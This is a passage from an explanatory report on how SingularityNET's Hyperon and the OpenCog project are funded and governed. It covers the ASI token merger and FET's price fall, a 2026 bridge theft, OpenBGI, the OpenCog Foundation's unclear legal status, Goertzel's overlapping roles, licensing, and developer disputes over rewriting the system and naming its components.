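No published headcount shows how many people SingularityNET pays to work on Hyperon. In 2026, Goertzel still referred to "my own team at SingularityNET", which was building OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with Hyperon's memory and reasoning. The work was clearly continuing, but this gives little indication of how many of the staff were developing Hyperon's core.

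### The token merger

SingularityNET made its biggest spending plans when enthusiasm for AI tokens was high. In March 2024 it formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. The three agreed to merge their tokens into one, and SingularityNET's token holders voted in favour. Goertzel became the alliance's chief executive. CoinGape put the value of the combined token at about $7.5 billion, counting every token that would exist.

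The first phase of the token merger began on 1 July 2024, according to CoinDesk's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*. Holders of AGIX and Ocean's token could exchange them for Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, which was later to become a new token named ASI. The merged token was still trading as FET in November 2026.

A shared token ties its members' finances together, because a large sale by any member can lower the value of the others' holdings. This became a dispute in October 2025, when Ocean Protocol left the alliance. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean wanted to regain control over its own token's economics. By Ocean's account, Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert its whole treasury into FET. Forkast reported that Ocean also called the alliance's governance "administratively heavy" and slow. Both Fetch.ai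 and SingularityNET disputed Ocean's description.

Ocean's former partners complained in turn about token transfers linked to Ocean. Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain transactions, found that wallets it linked to Ocean had converted 661 million of Ocean's tokens into about 286 million FET, then sent nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer, according to Unchained's *Ocean Protocol Accused of Dumping $120 Million in Fetch.ai Tokens*. People usually send tokens to such places to sell them, but the transfers do not prove that Ocean sold them all. Humayun Sheikh, Fetch.ai's chief executive, offered a $250,000 bounty for information about who controlled the wallets.

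The alliance survived, and Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* lists its members in 2026 as Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS, a computing company that joined in late 2024. The alliance's products include language models, rented computing power and ASI:Chain, a blockchain on which Goertzel wants to run Hyperon.

### A research budget that depends on a token

An organisation that keeps its reserves in tokens must sell some of them to pay programmers a predictable salary and to pay landlords and computer suppliers in ordinary money. If the token's price halves, the organisation must sell twice as many to pay the same salary.

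On 27 November 2026, FET traded at 12.5 cents, which was 53% lower than a year earlier and 96.4% below its peak of $3.45, according to InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap*. To pay $1 million in salaries that day, SingularityNET would have had to sell about 8 million FET, compared with 3.8 million a year earlier and 290,000 at the peak. All the FET issued so far was worth about $340 million, less than a twentieth of the $7.5 billion value that CoinGape had reported for the planned merger.

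The token's price also has little to do with how well the research is going. FET lost most of its value after Hyperon's alpha release, but there is no sign that investors sold because they had tested Hyperon and were disappointed. A research director with this kind of budget may have to dismiss people in the middle of a promising project because demand for cryptocurrency has fallen. A boom can also fund more work than the research results justify.

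The $53 million hardware plan suggests that SingularityNET had a good deal to spend in 2024. It could have protected itself against the later fall in token prices by selling tokens while prices were high and keeping the proceeds in dollars, but without accounts it is impossible to tell how much it set aside. Its finances in late 2026 are therefore uncertain, though paying for research out of its tokens has almost certainly become harder.

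A theft in September 2026 added to SingularityNET's difficulties. According to Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, an attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure. The attacker targeted a bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains by taking them out of use on one and issuing the same number on another. With access to valid signatures, the attacker could make the bridge issue tokens without taking any out of use elsewhere. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reported that the attacker created 900 million counterfeit AGIX, almost as many as the original supply, and also took 8.7 million genuine FET from Fetch.ai's bridge.

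The attacker made about $2.25 million in all. Roughly $1.2 million of that came from a hurried sale of the FET, and the price of FET fell by 5%. The attacker also emptied 16 wallets, four of which analysts had previously linked to staff at SingularityNET or its sister project NuNet, and took $289,575 from a payroll contract. The payroll money was in USDC, a token whose issuer keeps its price at one dollar, so at least one employer in this group was already protecting its wages from swings in the price of its own token.

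### TrueAGI, OpenBGI and the case for the model

Goertzel has also set up organisations that could bring in money from customers and investors. In October 2024 he signed his messages as chief executive of SingularityNET, the alliance and TrueAGI, a company that aims to sell Hyperon-based products to businesses. Such sales could support the research whatever happened to the token, but no published figures show that they have.

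In 2026 Goertzel announced another organisation, OpenBGI, short for "beneficial general intelligence". In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he divided it into two bodies. OpenBGI Foundation is to permanently control the mission and the open-source research code, including Hyperon, which it will develop with SingularityNET and outside volunteers. OpenBGI Labs is to earn money through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. SingularityNET and the alliance would distribute the software across a decentralised network and supply tokens "where needed", so tokens have a smaller part in this plan than in 2017.

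The argument for all these arrangements is that nobody should own the first AGI. Goertzel thinks that if a single faction can take over the infrastructure for AGI, one almost certainly will, and that well-meaning founders will not keep their promises for long under pressure from investors. He would rather develop AGI the way people developed Linux, in the open and with control spread widely. He also sees a commercial advantage, since governments and regulated industries will hesitate to rely on software they cannot inspect or that a new owner could redirect. A token suits this argument because it raises money from many people without giving any investor the power to close the code.

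The open-source licence already provides much of this protection, whoever pays the programmers. A token sale does not spread control over their work very far, because SingularityNET chooses its staff and decides which projects to invite for its grants. Token holders can vote on some large questions, but those who bought the most tokens may care more about the tokens' price than about AGI.

Goertzel cites OpenAI as an example of what goes wrong, describing it as a commercial company attached to "a nonprofit with no money and no teeth". OpenBGI will also have a non-commercial foundation beside a commercial arm. He says its governance will be irrevocable, but a foundation with permanent rights over the code still needs someone to pay the code's developers. When he announced OpenBGI, he had not yet built the organisation that was to pay them, and he was asking investors who could put in "meaningful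 capital" to email him. He told them that human-level AGI might be only 12 to 18 months away, though it could easily take three or four years.

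## The foundation's legal status, its leaders and control of the code

Goertzel's plan for OpenBGI would give a foundation permanent control of the research code. OpenCog has had its own foundation since 2011, but it is hard to find a technical decision that its board made. The people who wrote the code, or the organisations that paid them, made most decisions.

### What is known about the foundation

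The OpenCog Foundation describes itself, in a text that LittleSis copied, as a non-profit that exists "to foster research", guide the project, and encourage universities and research centres to use the software. OpenCog's wiki describes the foundation as the project's formal host and has a request for donations. An undated article excerpted on Pearltrees, a bookmarking site, lists Goertzel as chairman of the board, and SingularityNET still gave him that title in 2024.

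No company registration, tax return or accounts for the foundation have been found, so it is unclear where it is incorporated, whether it is tax-exempt, who besides Goertzel sits on its board, and how much money it has handled. Such records may still exist under a slightly different name or in a register that is hard to search. If the foundation is a small American charity, it may have had little to file, because charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can send the tax authority a short notice without accounts.

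A small income would be consistent with what is known about OpenCog's funding, most of which went to or through other organizations. The Hong Kong government paid a university, Epstein's donations went partly through Humanity+, and Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET paid their own staff. The foundation lists financial supporters of OpenCog, including a Proteus Foundation whose contribution is unknown, but does not say that their money passed through its own accounts.

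Goertzel also chairs the AGI Society, a nonprofit for AGI researchers founded in the same year and much easier to look into. AGI Society's *Governance* gives Delaware as its place of registration, names the eight directors of its first board in September 2011, and links to its constitution. AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* lists six directors in 2026, all from the original eight. A board this stable may not be strict, but outsiders can find out who the directors are, check the registration with Delaware and compare the board's conduct with its written rules.

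### Goertzel's overlapping offices

Goertzel has held a post at nearly every organisation that paid for OpenCog or passed on money to it. He was vice chairman of Humanity+, according to *Ben Goertzel*, a profile on Epstein Exposed, a site that indexes the Epstein files. LittleSis' *Gino Yu has/had a position (Collaborator) at OpenCog Foundation* includes notes on the Hong Kong robot grant, apparently in Goertzel's words, that list two of "my companies", Novamente and Practical Visionaries Limited, as partners. The sources often show that he held a post at a particular time, but not when he started or left.

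| Organisation | Part in OpenCog | Goertzel's office | Known dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente LLC | Supplied code and staff, later the Hong Kong matching contributions | Founder and chief executive | From 2001; still his company in 2013–14 |
| SIAI | Paid programmers | Director of Research | By February 2008, until late 2009 or 2010 |
| OpenCog Foundation | Hosts the project | Chair | Foundation dates from 2011; chair in 2024 |
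| Humanity+ | Passed on donations | Vice chairman | During the Hong Kong grants |
| Practical Visionaries Limited | Partner in the robot grant | Owner | 2013–14 |
| Hanson Robotics | Employed developers | Chief scientist | In post in 2017 |
| SingularityNET | Pays for Hyperon | Co-founder and chief executive | From 2017; chief executive in 2024 |

Because Goertzel held so many posts, he could act quickly and with little money. A Hong Kong grant required a company to sponsor it, a research plan and programmers who knew the software. He could commit the company, write much of the plan and recruit people he had worked with for years.

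The drawback is that few people were in a position to object. A sponsor normally checks whether the research is worth the money, and the project's host checks whether the sponsor's wishes are good for the project. When the same person represents both, those checks may never be made. The usual safeguard is for an officer with an interest on both sides to declare it and leave the vote to colleagues. Without minutes from the foundation's board, it is impossible to tell whether Goertzel did so.

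Goertzel does not seem to have grown rich from the arrangement, since in 2013 he was thinking of cashing in a small pension fund to pay Novamente's share of the grants. The greater risk was probably to the research, because funders relied heavily on Goertzel, who had designed CogPrime, to tell them how well it was working.

Goertzel proposed giving donors at least one seat on the management board of a four-year, $3 million project that he hoped to start in January 2012. The other members would have been Goertzel himself and Gino Yu of PolyU. The board would have met twice a year and approved the hiring of directors. Goertzel suggested that either the OpenCog Foundation or Humanity+ could receive the money, but mentioned American tax-exempt status only for Humanity+. No funder is known to have accepted the proposal.

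### The people who ran the project in 2008

People other than Goertzel did most of the daily work of running OpenCog. In the oldest part of its developer mailing list, from March to May 2008, David Hart and Joel Pitt wrote most of the messages that weren't sent by an automatic code-testing program, and Goertzel wrote only a handful. Hart, SIAI's Director of Open Source Projects, looked after the mailing lists, the blog and the code hosting. Pitt wrote code, reported on his progress and raised questions about documentation. When he later led the Hong Kong team, he still programmed as well as managed, according to OpenCog (2011).

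Cassio Pennachin, Goertzel's long-time partner, joined discussions about how to arrange the code and about a command-line shell for OpenCog. His work is less well documented than Hart's or Pitt's. Linas Vepstas was on the list by 2008, fixing failed builds among other things, and later became the chief developer of the AtomSpace.

OpenCog's code was then in a private repository at Vettalabs, a software company. On 18 May, Hart (2008), in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS*, proposed moving it to Launchpad, a public hosting site. He wanted to finish by Friday 23 May because Google's summer students were to start coding the following Monday. Gustavo Gama, the programmer SIAI paid full-time, copied the code across within two days. He had first added copyright notices and authors' names to the files by hand. Gama (2008) warned that he had probably missed some authors because there were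 so many files.

The next day Gama told Hart he could not find a way to set the version newcomers would download by default. He guessed that only Hart, as the project's registered owner on Launchpad, could do it. At that point the funder's staff controlled the public copy of the code.

### The licence and the copyright

In April 2008 Vepstas thought that Hart was the "final decision maker" on the licence. Hart (2008) replied that the matter was complicated, set out a plan and invited comments. He favoured the Affero licence with an exception borrowed from GNU Classpath, another free-software project. The exception would keep the Affero terms from applying to plug-ins, so people could write plug-ins under other licences, such as Apache, which allows closed products. P2P Foundation's *Open Cognition Project* quotes an early description of the project that gives its licences as "typically AGPL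 and Apache2".

Hart also wanted contributors to sign an agreement that gave SIAI copyright in their code while letting them keep their own copyright. SIAI could then change the licence without tracking down every contributor. It could also grant proprietary licences to companies, and Hart named Novamente as one such company. With a proprietary licence, Novamente could have built closed products on volunteers' work without publishing its changes. Goertzel was an officer of both organisations, so he would have had an interest on both sides of the deal. There is no evidence that SIAI ever granted a proprietary licence.

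It is also unclear how many contributors, if any, signed the agreement. The code that Novamente released carried a copyright notice in Novamente's name. Later contributors probably own what they wrote, unless their employers do. If some of them signed Hart's agreement, MIRI, as SIAI is now called, may still hold rights in their code. The OpenCog Foundation hosts the project, but that does not make it the owner of the code. It did not exist in 2008, and no transfer of copyright to it has turned up. People can still use the copies already released under the Affero licence, but if the copyright is scattered, nobody can easily change the licence of the whole system.

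The licence gave outsiders the right to use the code, but contributing was harder. In *Has anyone here ever tried to contribute to the OpenCog project?*, a forum discussion from about 2011, Louie accused Goertzel of holding back key components until someone paid him. Louie had downloaded OpenCog in November 2009 and found comments in the code about parts that Novamente had not yet released. It looked to Louie as though a volunteer would have to get a job with the team or get into its "inner circle".

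One of OpenCog's leaders answered that all the major features had been released during 2008 and 2009. The leader added that some other features existed only in code that Novamente had written in a hurry for customers, and that it was easier to write them again. Louie, who had never asked for help on the mailing list, then conceded that things might have improved. The accusation of holding the code hostage looks unfair, though Novamente did release it in stages.

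A developer in the same discussion gave a better reason for the lack of outside activity, saying that apart from the Hong Kong team and some students in China, people could contribute only through "loosely related contracts" that did not always advance OpenCog.

### The argument over a rewrite, 2021

By 2021 SingularityNET was paying for early work on Hyperon, the planned successor to OpenCog's core, while Vepstas, the core's chief developer, was still working on the existing AtomSpace. On 16 April, in *AGI Discussion Forum*, Goertzel (2021) invited OpenCog's mailing list to a series of video discussions about Hyperon. Vepstas replied that a description of Hyperon might be appropriate. He had seen some of the design documents but was evidently not part of the team planning Hyperon.

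Goertzel described two main parts of Hyperon, a distributed AtomSpace that would spread its knowledge over many computers and a new programming language, then called Atomese 2. He wanted to settle what the language had to do before deciding how much of the old code to keep. A prototype of Hyperon already existed and shared no code with OpenCog, but he said its relation to the final system was still undecided.

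Vepstas feared that Goertzel would "rewrite everything from scratch", and made three main objections:

1. The AtomSpace could already exchange data between computers. A program on one machine could send a query to another and get back only the matching results. Vepstas said this code had passed its tests and was ready for use.
2. Sending data over a network is always expensive. His newest storage system, which kept data on the local disk, ran at least ten times faster than the older one, which used a separate database. He thought the Hyperon designers were underestimating this cost.
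3. Rewrites usually go badly. In most cases, he wrote, they turn out to be "a dire mistake", and most of the others cost far more and take years longer than planned.

Vepstas had some experience relevant to this last warning, having worked as a programmer at IBM and founded start-ups, according to Lifeboat Foundation. He also offered a rule of thumb that when programmers say a job will take three to six months, their manager quietly multiplies the estimate by two to four, an executive doubles it again, and the executive is usually closest. A six-month job would therefore take two to four years.

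Another member of the list, Adrian Borucki, challenged the first objection, saying he thought Vepstas had described a *remote* AtomSpace, which answers requests from other machines. In a *distributed* one, a hundred machines might each hold part of the graph, search their parts at the same time and pool the results. In a separate reply to Goertzel that evening, Vepstas wrote that the AtomSpace supplied the mechanism and left the policy to its users. To search 23 machines, a user could write a simple program to pass on the query and collect the answers.

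Much of the technical dispute is about whether that is good enough. It probably is for a small group sharing data, but with a very large graph, the hard part is deciding which machine holds what and how to answer a query that needs data from several machines. Goertzel said that efficient searches of this kind were the main thing Hyperon needed, but he had no strong opinion on whether Vepstas's storage system could support them.

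Goertzel promised that the Hyperon team would "seriously" consider any advice from Vepstas, but could not guarantee that everyone would agree with it. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov were leading the work, and Goertzel said Bogdanov knew far more than he himself did about distributed databases. This was a reasonable way to treat technical advice, but it gave Vepstas no say in the outcome. Vepstas had found so many misconceptions in an earlier design document that he did not know where to begin. He saw little point in writing a detailed critique that the team might ignore, which made the team less likely to get criticism it needed from someone well placed to give it.

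The team rewrote most of the system and released the alpha three years after the argument, which fits Vepstas's warning about time. But the team also had to create a new language, so the three years do not show that building on the AtomSpace would have been quicker.

### The website and the names, 2023

Two years later both sides were planning to update OpenCog's website, and neither seems to have told the other. On 16 May 2023 Goertzel noticed this and put Vepstas in touch with Haley Lowy of SingularityNET, saying he did not want to be "in the middle".

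SingularityNET's plan was already well advanced. Lowy had a web designer, expected sketches of the pages the following week and hoped to have a new front page before that year's AGI conference. The page would present two versions of OpenCog, "Classic" and "Hyperon", and Hyperon would have its own site under OpenCog's address. Lowy's reason was that there was no good place to show people Hyperon's features and progress. Lowy also asked Vepstas what he wanted from a new site.

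The word "Classic" was the difficulty. Goertzel admitted that it had begun as a bad joke about Coca-Cola Classic, guessed that Vepstas might dislike it and asked for a better name. Software developers are likely to assume that a product called "classic" is finished, but Vepstas was still improving the AtomSpace and looking for users.

Vepstas (2023) answered a month later with four names:

- **OpenCog Classic** would cover only what the developers had abandoned, including Probabilistic Logic Networks, the original MOSES, GHOST and the Sophia code.
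- **OpenCog AtomSpace** would cover the working database, its networking and storage, and the Link Grammar language parser.
- **OpenCog Hyperon** would be, as he told Goertzel, "the stuff you're working on".
- **OpenCog Incubator** would hold unfinished experiments.

One of the experiments was a version of Hyperon that ran on top of the AtomSpace. Vepstas thought this would not be too hard to build and might work well, because the AtomSpace had been debugged and tuned for years. He called it "a kind of insurance policy" and acknowledged that Hyperon's developers did not want it. They had reason to avoid it, since every change to the new language might have required a change to an old database that somebody else maintained. Still, the experiment was an easy way to test the claim at the centre of the 2021 argument, and comparing the two systems on the same tasks would have been more useful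 than either side's predictions.

In May 2026, OpenCog's GitHub page largely followed Vepstas's scheme, but it replaced "Classic" with "Fossils" and added a category for current research. It described the fossils as educational experiments that "turned out to be unworkable". These included PLN and MOSES, two of the main parts of the design that Goertzel had spent years raising money to build. The two sides therefore agreed that much of the original software needed replacing, and they disagreed mainly about the database underneath it.

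The page called the AtomSpace "active, stable and supported" but had only one line on Hyperon, which said that SingularityNET was developing it. Both systems still shared OpenCog's name, though SingularityNET paid for Hyperon and the AtomSpace depended heavily on volunteers. A request for help said that OpenCog's commercial projects "don't pay the bills" and that there were far more ideas than time or money. It was addressed to bored programmers, graduate students and academics who wanted to combine symbolic AI with neural networks. Businesses could buy full-time support and investors were welcome to get in touch, with Vepstas as the contact for volunteers, businesses and investors alike.
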